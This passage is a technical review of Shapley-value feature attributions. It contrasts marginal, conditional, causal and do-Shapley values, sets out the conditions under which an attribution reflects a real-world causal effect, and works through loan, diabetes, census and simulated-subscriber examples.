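The derivation uses no causal knowledge about the world. In *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021) make interventions equally simple by assuming that the features do not cause one another in reality, and they accept that this makes their approach somewhat less general. Janzing and colleagues do not need this assumption because they intervene only on the program.

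Software must draw all the missing inputs together from one record, because the intervention leaves their dependence on each other intact. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a common alternative that draws each missing feature separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with the function x₁x₂ and two binary features that are always equal, with the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally likely. The average output is 0.5 over whole records but 0.25 over separate draws. The scores for the input (1, 1) therefore sum to 0.5 with whole records, which matches the derivation, and to 0.75 with separate draws, which does not.

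### Credit for an unused input

Janzing and colleagues use an even simpler function to show what goes wrong with conditional values. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so that the program ignores its second input. In the data the two features always agree, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) each making up half the records. For the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

| Inputs fixed | Conditional v | Marginal v |
|---|---|---|
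| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional and marginal values differ only in the third row. If we learn that x₂ is 1, we know that x₁ is also 1, so the conditional average rises to 1. If we instead set x₂ to 1, x₁ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the marginal average stays at 1/2. With conditional values, either feature adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so the scores are (1/4, 1/4). With marginal values, x₁ adds 1/2 in both orders and x₂ adds nothing, so the scores are (1/2, 0).

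Both pairs sum to 1/2, so checking local accuracy cannot reveal the error. The dummy axiom does not prevent the error either. It applies to the value function v, and x₂ is not a dummy in the conditional game because it carries information about x₁.

The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the list of features to explain, it received a non-zero conditional value but a marginal value of zero. Sundararajan and Najmi also found non-zero conditional values for the seven of ten features that a diabetes model did not use.

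Sundararajan and Najmi also identified an estimation problem. If nobody else in the data shares any of a person's exact values, fixing any one feature singles out that person's record. The first feature fixed then receives the entire attribution, so averaging over orders gives every feature the same score, regardless of the model. A little measurement noise is enough to cause this. Counting near matches as matches helps, but they found no clear rule for how close a match must be.

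Sundararajan and Najmi also object that marginal values can give different scores to features that play symmetric roles in the function. Take f = x + y, where x and y are independent and each is either 1 or 2. Suppose x is 2 in 90% of records and y is 2 in 10%. For the input (2, 2), x gets 0.1 and y gets 0.9, although the function is symmetric in x and y. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, because the score explains a departure from the average, and y is much further from its average than x is from its own. Their reply fits the causal reading, since setting x to 2 changes nothing in the 90% of records where x is already 2.

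Experiments have not settled whether marginal or conditional values are correct, because each side measured error against its own definition. Janzing and colleagues simulated linear models and took the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean as the correct score. That score equals the marginal value, so conditional values had to look worse whenever the features were correlated. In their simulations, Aas and colleagues took the conditional value as correct, so Kernel SHAP, which uses marginal averages, did badly. The choice can greatly change an explanation in practice. For one borrower in a mortgage model with 28 variables, Aas and colleagues found that the group of features that pushed the prediction most strongly towards default under their method pushed it most strongly away from default under Kernel SHAP.

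### Inputs that nobody would submit

Aas and colleagues want v(T) to be the best guess at the model's output when only the features in T are known. The conditional average is the best guess in that it minimises the squared error. *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (2021) reports a related argument, that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for conditional values, includes the independence approach for reference but advises against it. These are good reasons to use conditional values if the aim is to describe what a feature reveals about the output, but they don't address what happens when someone sets the feature.

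A more serious objection is that marginal averages depend on the model's outputs for people who could not exist. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) points out that the model was not trained on such inputs, which lie outside the region of realistic inputs (the "data manifold"), and may output anything there. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* notes that an average can even be undefined if it gives weight to a structurally impossible combination.

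The two features that always agree make the problem plain. Consider three models:

| Model | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (1, 1) | Marginal scores at (1, 1) | Conditional scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 0 | 1 | (5.5, −5) | (1/4, 1/4) |

No real record could tell these models apart, yet their marginal scores have little in common.

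Frye and colleagues demonstrated this on census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the entry for sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero in the second version, while the conditional values were similar for both. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes how Slack and colleagues built models that relied solely on a sensitive feature for realistic inputs. They altered the models' outputs for unrealistic inputs so that the feature still received no marginal credit.

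In the census model, the score of zero is correct for the input, because changing the entry for sex no longer affects the prediction. An auditor would want to know that the other entries contain enough information about sex to produce nearly the same predictions, but that is separate from the effect of the sex entry itself. The models that Slack and colleagues built are a stronger objection to marginal values. In those models, the score does not reveal a dependence that affects every real person, because unrealistic inputs dominate the average.

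In another experiment, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of them, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features took the opposite value, and a detector learned to flag these points with perfect accuracy. They counted an explanation as correct if it gave those five features the five largest scores. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the flagged points at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional values failed far less often. The marginal calculation combines readings of 0 with readings of 1, so it creates outliers even from normal points. Its scores still average the detector's true responses to these combined points, but they are of little use to someone asking why a point is unusual.

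Taufiq and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original derivation with Janzing, accept the objection about unrealistic inputs. They keep the intervention but average only over the results that fall in a chosen region Z, such as the region where data occur:

v(T) = E[ f(X) | do(X_T = x_T), X in Z ]

This protects the scores against manipulation outside Z, but it can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. Suppose f = x₁ and Z contains only the two pairs that occur. Fixing x₂ at 1 then leaves (1, 1) as the only permitted record, so the value of x₂ alone is 1 and the scores are again (1/4, 1/4).

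In this example, no method can use only realistic inputs and also satisfy both local accuracy and zero credit for unused inputs. The models x₁ and x₂ agree on every realistic input, so a method that uses only those inputs must give both models the same scores. But the other two conditions together require scores of (1/2, 0) for x₁ and (0, 1/2) for x₂.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. Their first case is a logistic regression that predicts loan default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with the average. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable, because the model is linear in the log odds and a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average.

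Chen and colleagues' second case uses measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depends on 40 of them. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did from a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Marginal values did about as well once they fitted a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and this took seconds instead of six hours. The biologist here wants to know about the genes, not the model. For someone who wants to know what the program's inputs do, the marginal value is the right choice, although its average may include effects that no real applicant will meet.

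### What a marginal Shapley value measures

To see which effects go into the average, take one order of the features and one background record r from the data. Let S be the features that come before feature i. The program runs twice. In both runs the features in S have the applicant's values and the features after i have the values from r. Feature i has the value from r in the first run and the applicant's value in the second. The marginal Shapley value is the difference between the runs, averaged over all orders and background records:

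φᵢ = average of [ f(x_S, xᵢ, r_after) − f(x_S, rᵢ, r_after) ]

Each term is the effect of a single intervention on the program. If the exact average is not zero, at least one term is not zero, so changing input i changes the output for some setting of the other inputs. A non-zero marginal value therefore meets the minimum requirement for a causal explanation of the model. A non-zero conditional value does not guarantee this, since the unused input in the earlier example had one.

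The guarantee doesn't specify which setting. Only the orders that put feature i last keep all the applicant's other values in place, and they make up 1/d of all orders. With ten features, nine-tenths of the weight falls on inputs that mix the applicant's values with other people's. The next table shows how far a score can be from the effect of changing one input. Each model has two yes-or-no inputs, which are both yes for the applicant and both no for the baseline.

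| Model | Shapley value of a | Change in output if only a is removed |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | −1 |
| Loan score, 10 + 20a + 10b + 40ab | 40 | −60 |
| 1 if at least one is present | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 if exactly one is present | 0 | +1 |

In the third model, the input a receives credit for an output that would have been the same without it. In the fourth, a raises the output when added first and lowers it when added second, and the two effects cancel to give a score of zero. A zero score is therefore not evidence that an input has no effect.

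### The additive case

The first row of the table is an instance of a general result. A model is additive if it is a sum of separate functions of each feature:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

The separate functions can be as curved as one likes. Changing feature i from rᵢ to xᵢ then changes the output by fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(rᵢ), whatever the other features are. The order makes no difference, so only the average over background records remains:

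φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[ fᵢ(Xᵢ) ]

This is a single effect, equal to the model's output at the applicant's value of the feature minus its average output over the feature's values in the data, with everything else held fixed. For a linear model it is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that marginal values recover additive models exactly even when the features are strongly dependent. Conditional values do not, because even for the additive model f = x₁ they give credit to features correlated with x₁.

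Additivity also lets us use attributions to predict the effect of changing an input. Suppose a score includes 3 points for every £1,000 of savings and the average applicant has £4,000. The attribution for savings is +18 for an applicant with £10,000 and +6 for one with £6,000. If the bank changed the first applicant's entry from £10,000 to £6,000, the score would fall by exactly the difference, 12 points.

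When features interact, the Shapley value includes the interactions in the scores of single features. Bordt and von Luxburg propose reporting them separately. Their full decomposition of the loan score lists the 40 interaction points as their own item, so an applicant can see that losing the job would lower the score by 20 + 40 = 60 points. The decomposition can become very large, because d features have 2^d possible combinations, and a random forest they examined relied on interactions among many features at once.

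*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows how interactions can mislead a doctor who uses a model of heart disease. In its example, a patient aged 43 has a marginal value of −0.22 for age. Patients aged 53 have values near zero, so the doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. For one patient in the data, the age values of similar patients also rose with age, but the prediction fell when Günther and colleagues raised the patient's age and kept the other inputs fixed. This can happen because the prediction is the sum of the values for all inputs, and changing the age can also change the value for another input, such as chest pain during exercise.

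Günther and colleagues prove that each score depends only on its own feature if and only if the model is additive. They also prove an approximate version for a limited region, such as a patient and the 50 most similar patients. A feature's score can vary among patients in the region who have the same value of that feature. If this variance averages at most ε for each of the d features, some additive model matches the original in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. The bound can be loose. With ten features and ε = 0.0001, it allows a typical error of 0.1, nearly half the size of the age score in the example. It also limits only the average error over the region, so it doesn't guarantee the effect for any one patient. They therefore add a direct check, in which they vary the age of every patient in the region, rerun the model, and plot the largest and smallest changes around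 the scores. If the band between these is wide, the scores are a poor guide to what changing the age would do.

### The matching condition for gradients

A gradient needs no rule for missing features. The slope of the output with respect to feature i is the limit of

[ f(x with xᵢ raised by h) − f(x) ] / h

as h shrinks to zero. The top line is the effect of raising one input by h with all the others at the applicant's own values. The slope is therefore the rate of an intervention effect at the actual input, whereas a Shapley value averages over many hybrid inputs.

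*Local Additive Feature Attribution* classifies all gradient methods as associational unless one adds assumptions about how the data arose. This is fair for claims about the world but too strict for claims about the program, because the definition of a slope involves no data distribution. Chen and colleagues likewise describe a linear model's coefficients, which are its slopes, as an interventional kind of explanation.

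As saturation showed, a slope gives only the effect of an infinitesimal change. Multiplying it by h gives the exact effect of a change of size h only if the output is linear in that feature over the whole distance. If the slope changes at a rate of at most M, the error is at most Mh²/2. When a feature can only be 0 or 1, small changes are impossible, and the slope depends on values the feature cannot take.

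Integrated Gradients moves all the features together from the baseline to the input, so its attribution to feature i can differ from the effect of moving that feature alone. The two are equal for a smooth additive model, because the slope in feature i depends only on feature i and the integral is fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ), where x′ᵢ is the baseline value. Averaging this difference over baselines drawn from the data gives the marginal Shapley value, so additivity is sufficient for both methods to give the effect of changing one input by itself.

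### What the algebra leaves open

The marginal average equals the effect of an intervention as long as the program's inputs cause its output. Additivity is a stronger condition, and one cannot show by algebra that a particular model satisfies it. If the model is too complicated to read, someone has to change inputs and rerun it, as Günther and colleagues do. Whether the outputs for impossible applicants deserve any weight cannot be settled by proof either, because it depends on what the explanation is for.

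The derivation also does not depend on how the real features affect one another or the outcome, so it applies in the same way whether the model's inputs cause the outcome or are only symptoms of it.

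## Conditions for reading an attribution as a cause in the world

Rerunning the bank's model with a different income cannot show whether a pay rise would make the applicant more likely to repay. A statistician could estimate that from existing records by comparing people with different incomes and adjusting for whatever else differs between them. Training a prediction model sometimes produces the same adjustment incidentally, and the model's attributions then describe effects in the world.

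### From partial dependence to the effect of an intervention

A partial dependence curve shows a model's average output as one feature varies. To find the curve's height at an income of £30,000, software enters £30,000 for every person in the data, leaves their other features as they are, and averages the model's outputs. For feature i at the value x, this is

PDᵢ(x) = E[ f(x, X_rest) ]

which is also the marginal value function with one feature fixed. Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the formula matches Pearl's back-door adjustment, which gives the effect of an intervention from observations alone:

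E[ Y | do(Xᵢ = x) ] = E[ m(x, X_rest) ]

Here Y is the outcome, and m(x, r) is the average outcome among people whose features have the values x and r. A model trained to predict Y approximates m. If f equals m, the two right-hand sides are the same, and the curve gives the average outcome if someone set feature i to x. The adjustment formula holds only if the other features satisfy the back-door condition, which means they block every path with an arrow into feature i (a back-door path) and include none of feature i's effects.

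Suppose a model predicts storms from a barometer needle and the air pressure. Its curve for the needle is flat, because the needle adds nothing once we know the pressure. A model that has only the needle predicts a 0.6 chance of a storm when the needle is low, although pushing the needle down would leave the chance at 0.1.

In an additive model, a marginal Shapley value is the height of this curve at the person's own value minus the curve's average height over the data. The average cancels when we compare two people with the values x and x′, so if the back-door condition holds and the model fits,

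φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′) = E[ Y | do(Xᵢ = x) ] − E[ Y | do(Xᵢ = x′) ]

The difference between their scores is then the average effect of moving the feature from x′ to x.

Interactions weaken this link, because SHAP values include them while the curve shows only a feature's main effect, as *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) explains. Take the earlier loan score, 10 + 20a + 10b + 40ab. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the curve for a steady job rises from 15 to 55, an average effect of 40 points. For applicants with savings, the job's Shapley value is 25 with a job and −25 without one, a difference of 50. The job's actual effect is 60 points with savings and 20 without, so the difference of 50 matches neither effect nor their average. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) derives the general result that a marginal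 Shapley value is the centred curve plus a share of each interaction. When features are independent, as here, the interactions cancel if we average the Shapley values over the other features.

### What has to hold

A difference between two people's scores for a feature can therefore stand for an effect in the world under these conditions:

1. The model's output is close to the average outcome for people with the same features.
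2. The features include enough of the confounders to block every back-door path.
3. The other features include no mediators, which would absorb part of the effect, and no colliders that open a path the remaining features leave unblocked.
4. The data contain enough people at the values compared. If a barometer never errs, no record shows a low needle at high pressure, and the model has to extrapolate.
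5. The feature interacts little with the others.

An analyst can check the fit, the coverage of the data and the interactions by examining the model and its training data. Checking the conditions on confounders, mediators and colliders requires a causal graph, which the data alone do not determine. If the outcome affects the feature, no choice of other features will make the attribution causal. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses a student's grade to estimate how long the student studied. The estimate may be good, but raising the grade won't change the hours studied.

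Zhao and Hastie also tried the method on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. To read the curve for air pollution causally, they assumed that pollution affects none of the other features, such as crime and the number of rooms, and that those features block every back-door path. The curves from three kinds of model suggested that prices barely respond to pollution until it reaches a fairly high level, where they drop. One model's curve behaved oddly near the drop, and they leave open whether the drop is causal or the result of remaining confounding. Their caution seems right, since nobody had tested the assumptions about the graph.

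In the same data, average prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres, but with the other features held fixed, the model's predictions fall with distance, with most of the fall very close to the centre. Both patterns can hold because outlying areas may have less crime, which raises their prices, while buyers choosing between two otherwise similar areas pay more for the nearer one. Under Zhao and Hastie's assumptions, the pollution curve shows a total effect and the distance curve only a direct one.

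### One model, several kinds of effect

Epidemiologists call the resulting mistake the "Table 2 fallacy". The first table in a medical paper usually describes the participants, and the second often lists the coefficient of every variable in one model. Westreich and Greenland (2013) show in *The Table 2 Fallacy* that interpreting all these coefficients in the same way leads to errors even if the model is correct.

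Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke over ten years. Age affects smoking, age and smoking both affect the chance of HIV infection, and all three affect the risk of stroke. The researchers fit one model of stroke risk with HIV, smoking and age as inputs. The last column of the table below adds an unmeasured factor that affects both smoking and stroke.

| Variable | What its coefficient measures | With the unmeasured factor |
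|---|---|---|
| HIV | Total effect | Still the total effect |
| Smoking | Direct effect, without the part through HIV | Confounded |
| Age | Direct effect, without the parts through smoking and HIV | Biased, because smoking is now a collider |

The model can be used to estimate the effect of HIV with or without the unmeasured factor. But it has to include smoking to do so, and including smoking biases the coefficient for age when the unmeasured factor is present.

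A SHAP bar chart also lists every feature of one model side by side, so readers can easily make the same mistake. Suppose that income affects missed payments, and that both directly affect repayment. The model must include income, a confounder, to give the total effect of missed payments. But it must leave out missed payments, a mediator, to give the total effect of income, so no single set of features gives both. *Reflection on modern methods* likewise concludes that estimating the effect of a different exposure by regression generally requires a different model. Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, meaning the effect of changing one feature while the others keep the values they had before the change.

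Even a correct total effect depends on how people currently behave. Zhao and Hastie describe a model of pneumonia deaths that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. As a matter of policy, hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. If this policy explains the whole pattern, asthma did reduce deaths in those hospitals, because it led to extra care. A hospital that used the prediction to keep asthma patients out of intensive care would take away the treatment that lowered their risk.

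### A simulation with known effects

The true effects are rarely known for real data, but Dillon and colleagues know them for their simulated subscribers because they wrote the program that generates the data. It creates 10,000 customers with eight recorded features and two hidden ones, the customer's need for the product and the number of bugs encountered. Need, the confounder behind the misleading scores for bug reports, also affects the discount. Dillon and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on the recorded features and compared the model's SHAP scores with the effects of setting each feature in the program.

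| Feature | True effect on renewal | SHAP scores | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional economy | Positive | Positive | Independent of other causes of renewal |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Hidden need raises both |
| Discount | Slightly positive | Negative | Customers with less need get larger discounts |
| Advertising spend | None | Positive | Usage and recent upgrades raise both |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive but too small | The model credits later interactions instead |

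The discount gets the wrong sign because sales staff in the simulated company offer bigger discounts to customers who need the product less, and the loss from low need far outweighs the benefit of the discount. In the code, the largest possible discount adds less than 0.2 to the log odds of renewal, while one extra unit of need, roughly its standard deviation, adds 1.26 directly.

Advertising gets a misleading score even though the data include both of its confounders, usage and time since the last upgrade. The training method favours simple models, and advertising spend summarises both confounders in one number, so the model uses it in place of them. The model predicts renewal well for customers like those in the data, but it fits poorly for causal purposes because it doesn't separate advertising from its confounders.

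Sales calls are hard to attribute correctly because most of their effect is mediated by other variables. In the program, a call adds 0.005 to a customer's renewal score directly, 0.015 through the interaction it produces, and about 0.018 by increasing the customer's need for the product. If the model includes interactions, the attributions assign much of the call's effect to them. When Dillon and colleagues retrained the model on sales calls alone, the attributions came closer to the true effect. Retraining works here because the program assigns sales calls at random.

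### Double machine learning

Dillon and colleagues then tried to recover the effects with double machine learning, a method designed for causal estimates. To test whether advertising affects renewal, an analyst trains one model to predict advertising spend from the other features and another to predict renewal from the same features. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the actual value and checks whether the differences for advertising predict the differences for renewal. If advertising works, customers who saw more of it than predicted should also renew more often than predicted.

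The method found no evidence that advertising has an effect (P = 0.85), which agrees with the true effect of zero. It estimated a large negative effect for the discount, although the true effect is slightly positive. The part of the discount left after adjustment still reflects the customer's need for the product, which the analyst has no record of and so can't subtract. If the analyst adjusts for interactions when testing sales calls, the estimate also leaves out any effect the calls have through those interactions. The method estimates an average slope for all customers rather than the individual scores that people want from SHAP.

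When a confounder is unmeasured, Dillon and colleagues recommend an experiment or some other source of randomness. For example, a company could email a random half of its customers to encourage them to try a product feature, then compare the two groups to estimate the feature's effect.

They also suggest that adjusting for a feature is generally safer than leaving it out when its role is unclear, because unnecessary adjustment tends to hide or split real effects, while missing adjustment tends to create spurious ones. Colliders are an important exception, because adjusting for one can also create a spurious effect.

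### The breakfast that seems to protect against diabetes

Martin and Haufe build their breakfast example on the formula

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes, whatever they eat. Suppose that carbohydrate is in grams and a patient's reading is 130. Bayes' rule gives the probability of diabetes for three breakfasts:

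| Carbohydrate | Expected reading without diabetes | Expected reading with diabetes | Probability of diabetes at 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 93 | 133 | 0.99 |
| 60 g | 109 | 149 | 0.21 |
| 100 g | 125 | 165 | 0.0004 |

As before, a large breakfast explains the high reading, so diabetes is less likely. All three predictions are correct, but if every patient ate 100 g, 15% would still have diabetes.

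The best possible model meets most of the conditions for a causal reading. Its log odds of diabetes are

0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate − 43.7

which is additive, fits perfectly and has no hidden confounder. With an average breakfast of 60 g, the marginal Shapley value of a 100 g breakfast is −0.16 × (100 − 60) = −6.4. Integrated Gradients gives the same score if the baseline is the average patient, and the gradient is −0.16 per gram everywhere. These numbers correctly describe what happens when someone edits the carbohydrate entry and leaves the glucose entry alone. They fail as claims about breakfast because glucose is an effect of both breakfast and diabetes. The positive score for a high glucose reading has no causal meaning in the world either, since in this example diabetes raises glucose and not the reverse.

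Most people would notice that the breakfast score is misleading, but the problem is harder to spot in a second simulation by Martin and Haufe. In this one, the patients fast, and the features are glucose, long-term average blood sugar and body mass index. On its own, a high body mass index is associated with a higher risk of diabetes, as in reality. But its Shapley values point towards a lower risk, because both sugar measurements are colliders between body mass index and diabetes. A reader who took the scores as advice might conclude that gaining weight protects against diabetes.

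The problem affects both the conditional Shapley values that Martin and Haufe calculated and the marginal value of −6.4 above, so changing how the software fills in missing features doesn't solve it. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) also reports that, in a simulation with a known causal graph, conditional values were closer than marginal ones to scores calculated from the graph but still differed significantly from them. Corrections that use such scores, including Martin and Haufe's, need the graph as an input.

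Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, conclude that a feature's Shapley value doesn't reflect its causal relationship with the outcome. They studied this in Bayesian networks, which are graphs that encode which variables are independent given others. The value isn't a reliable guide to prediction either. Removing a feature with a low value can make predictions worse, and removing one with a high value may not, for example when other features carry the same information.

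### Correlated features and retrained models

Retraining a model can change a feature's score without changing the feature's effect on the outcome. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 boosted-tree models on a standard breast cancer dataset, each with a different random seed. They ranked the features in each model by average absolute SHAP value. Two of the features, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98. Pairs of models disagreed about which of the two was more important 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

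Part of this disagreement arose because each seed also changed which patients were in the training and test data. When Caraker and colleagues kept the split fixed, the number of feature pairs on which models disagreed more than 10% of the time fell from 162 to 102, out of 435. Correlation alone doesn't produce the problem. Two other features with a correlation of 0.82 swapped places only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more useful to the models.

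They also prove a theorem about such rankings. Suppose one model scores perimeter above area, and a retrained model scores area above perimeter. A single ranking that places one above the other must contradict one model's scores. The proof assumes that retraining can produce both orders for any two features in a correlated group. Their formulas for how unequal the scores become need further axioms. One is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it, which held only roughly in their tests. The theorem concerns global rankings, not the scores for one patient. Caraker and colleagues argue that individual scores are at least as unstable on average, but this argument holds only if the variation between models is roughly independent of the variation between patients.

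For a world-level reading, the instability indicates too little data at the values compared. Almost no sample combines a large perimeter with a small area, so the data hardly constrain what a model does with that combination. Models that predict equally well can then divide the credit differently, as the models x₁ and x₂ did when their two features always agreed.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models. Averages over 25 models still disagreed about perimeter and area 30% of the time. The rate fell to zero with 50, but they had only 50 models to draw from, so they may have been comparing the same average with itself. Averaging can make a ranking more stable, but it doesn't remove confounding. In the subscriber simulation, retrained models that all used advertising as a stand-in for usage and upgrades would give it a steady positive score even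 though it has no effect on renewal.

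## Shapley values computed with a causal graph

A causal graph can affect two parts of a Shapley calculation, the orders in which features are added and the value function that fills in the missing features. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several variants that use a graph in one or both. Some variants divide up the model's prediction and others divide up the real outcome, so two variants can give the same person's features different scores even with the same graph.

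### One chain, several answers

Let x₁ be an applicant's income and x₂ their savings, both in thousands of pounds above the average, so both have mean zero. Suppose a bank's score depends only on savings, with f = x₂. Each extra £1,000 of income raises savings by £500 on average. The applicant's values are (2, 3), so each method divides 3 points between income and savings.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the value function

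v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The formula resembles the one for marginal Shapley values, but the intervention changes the applicant's real income, and therefore their savings, rather than just an entry on the form.

| Features set | Marginal v | Causal v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 0 | 1 |
| Savings | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

With the causal value function, income adds 1 if it comes first, and savings then add 2. If savings come first, they add 3 and income adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.5 for income and 2.5 for savings, while the marginal values are 0 and 3.

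*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) proposes averaging only over feature orders that put known causes before their effects. Income must then come first, which gives scores of (1, 2). All three pairs of scores sum to 3, so local accuracy is no basis for choosing among them.

Heskes and colleagues also split each score into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the prediction when the feature takes its new value and the missing features keep their old distribution. The indirect part comes from how the missing features respond to that new value. Income's 0.5 is entirely indirect, and the 2.5 for savings is entirely direct. Marginal values have no indirect part.

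Now suppose the correlation is the same but the arrow runs from savings to income, because savings produce investment income. Setting income no longer changes savings, so the causal values become (0, 3). The table adds two more possible explanations of the correlation.

| Source of the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income affects savings | (0, 3) | (0.5, 2.5) | (1, 2) | (0.5, 2.5) |
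| Savings affect income | (0, 3) | (0.5, 2.5) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Hidden common cause | (0, 3) | (0.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 2.5) | (0, 3) |
| Each affects the other | (0, 3) | (0.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 2.5) |

Marginal and conditional values are the same in every row because they use no graph. Asymmetric values, as Frye and colleagues define them, fill in missing features by conditioning, so they give income credit even when a hidden common cause produces the whole correlation. Heskes and colleagues prove that causal values equal marginal values if hidden common causes account for all the dependence among the features, and equal conditional values if mutual influence accounts for all of it.

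This is consistent with the earlier derivation of marginal values, which concerned the entries fed to the program. A causal Shapley value combines effects in the world with the program's response to them. It describes how the bank's score would change if the applicant's real income were different and their savings had time to respond. That is useful to an applicant who hopes to raise the score by earning more, but it doesn't show whether they would repay the loan.

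### Putting causes first

Frye and colleagues object to the symmetry axiom. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information and symmetry divides the credit equally, but an analyst may want to give it all to the cause. Without symmetry, any weighting of the feature orderings satisfies the other three axioms, so the analyst can choose one that respects causal knowledge.

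They tried this on a network that predicts income from census data with 85% accuracy. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. The conditional values had given that credit to the features further down the chain.

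Reversing the order gives a test for discrimination. In two simulated sets of university admissions, women applied more often to the more competitive department. In one set, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. Frye and colleagues put department before gender, so that gender's score measured only what gender added once department was known. The score was zero for the first set and positive for the second, as they had hoped. But the test could mislead with real applicants. If an unrecorded ability affects both the choice of department and admission, department is a collider, and gender can receive a nonzero score even without discrimination.

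An order can also produce a striking explanation that has little to do with causes. Frye and colleagues used time order to explain a network that detected epileptic seizures from one-second brain recordings of 178 steps each. The asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values stayed spread over the whole recording. The early steps have larger asymmetric values because they come first in the order. Each recording is an arbitrary second of brain activity, so its early steps are no more informative than its late ones.

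Heskes and colleagues identify another weakness of asymmetric Shapley values. Suppose a function is 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present, and all four combinations are equally common. When the output is 1, the asymmetric and causal methods both give each feature 1/4. Adding a zero-strength arrow from the first feature to the second changes the asymmetric values to 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, but leaves the causal values unchanged.

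One comparison of the methods used data on daily bike hire in Washington, D.C., a boosted-tree model, and a graph in which the season affects the weather. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, which is low for October and high for December. The model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 hires, respectively. The marginal Shapley values were nearly the same on both days and attributed the predictions mainly to temperature. The asymmetric values attributed them mainly to the season, and the causal values attributed them to both temperature and season.

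Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal values here because people tend to explain an event by comparing it with what is normal. They accept that people may favour the root cause when events follow one another in time, which would support the asymmetric values. No experiment on bike hire could decide between the two, since they differ only in how they divide the same effects among the features. Heskes and colleagues call for user studies to find out which explanations suit practitioners.

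### Explaining the outcome instead of the prediction

To explain repayment itself, the value function has to contain the real outcome Y in place of the model's output. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, call the result do-Shapley values:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The difference matters whenever a model uses a stand-in for the true cause. Suppose repayment depends only on income, with each £1,000 adding one point to Y, while the bank's score still depends only on savings. The causal Shapley values of the score remain (0.5, 2.5), but the do-Shapley values are (2, 0). The do-Shapley values sum to 2, the expected outcome when both features are set to the applicant's values, rather than to the prediction of 3.

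Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four conditions. The scores must sum to the expected outcome when all features are set by intervention. A feature that never affects the outcome must get zero, and features with the same effects must get the same score. The scores of any set of features must also sum to a weighted least squares approximation of the effect of intervening on those features.

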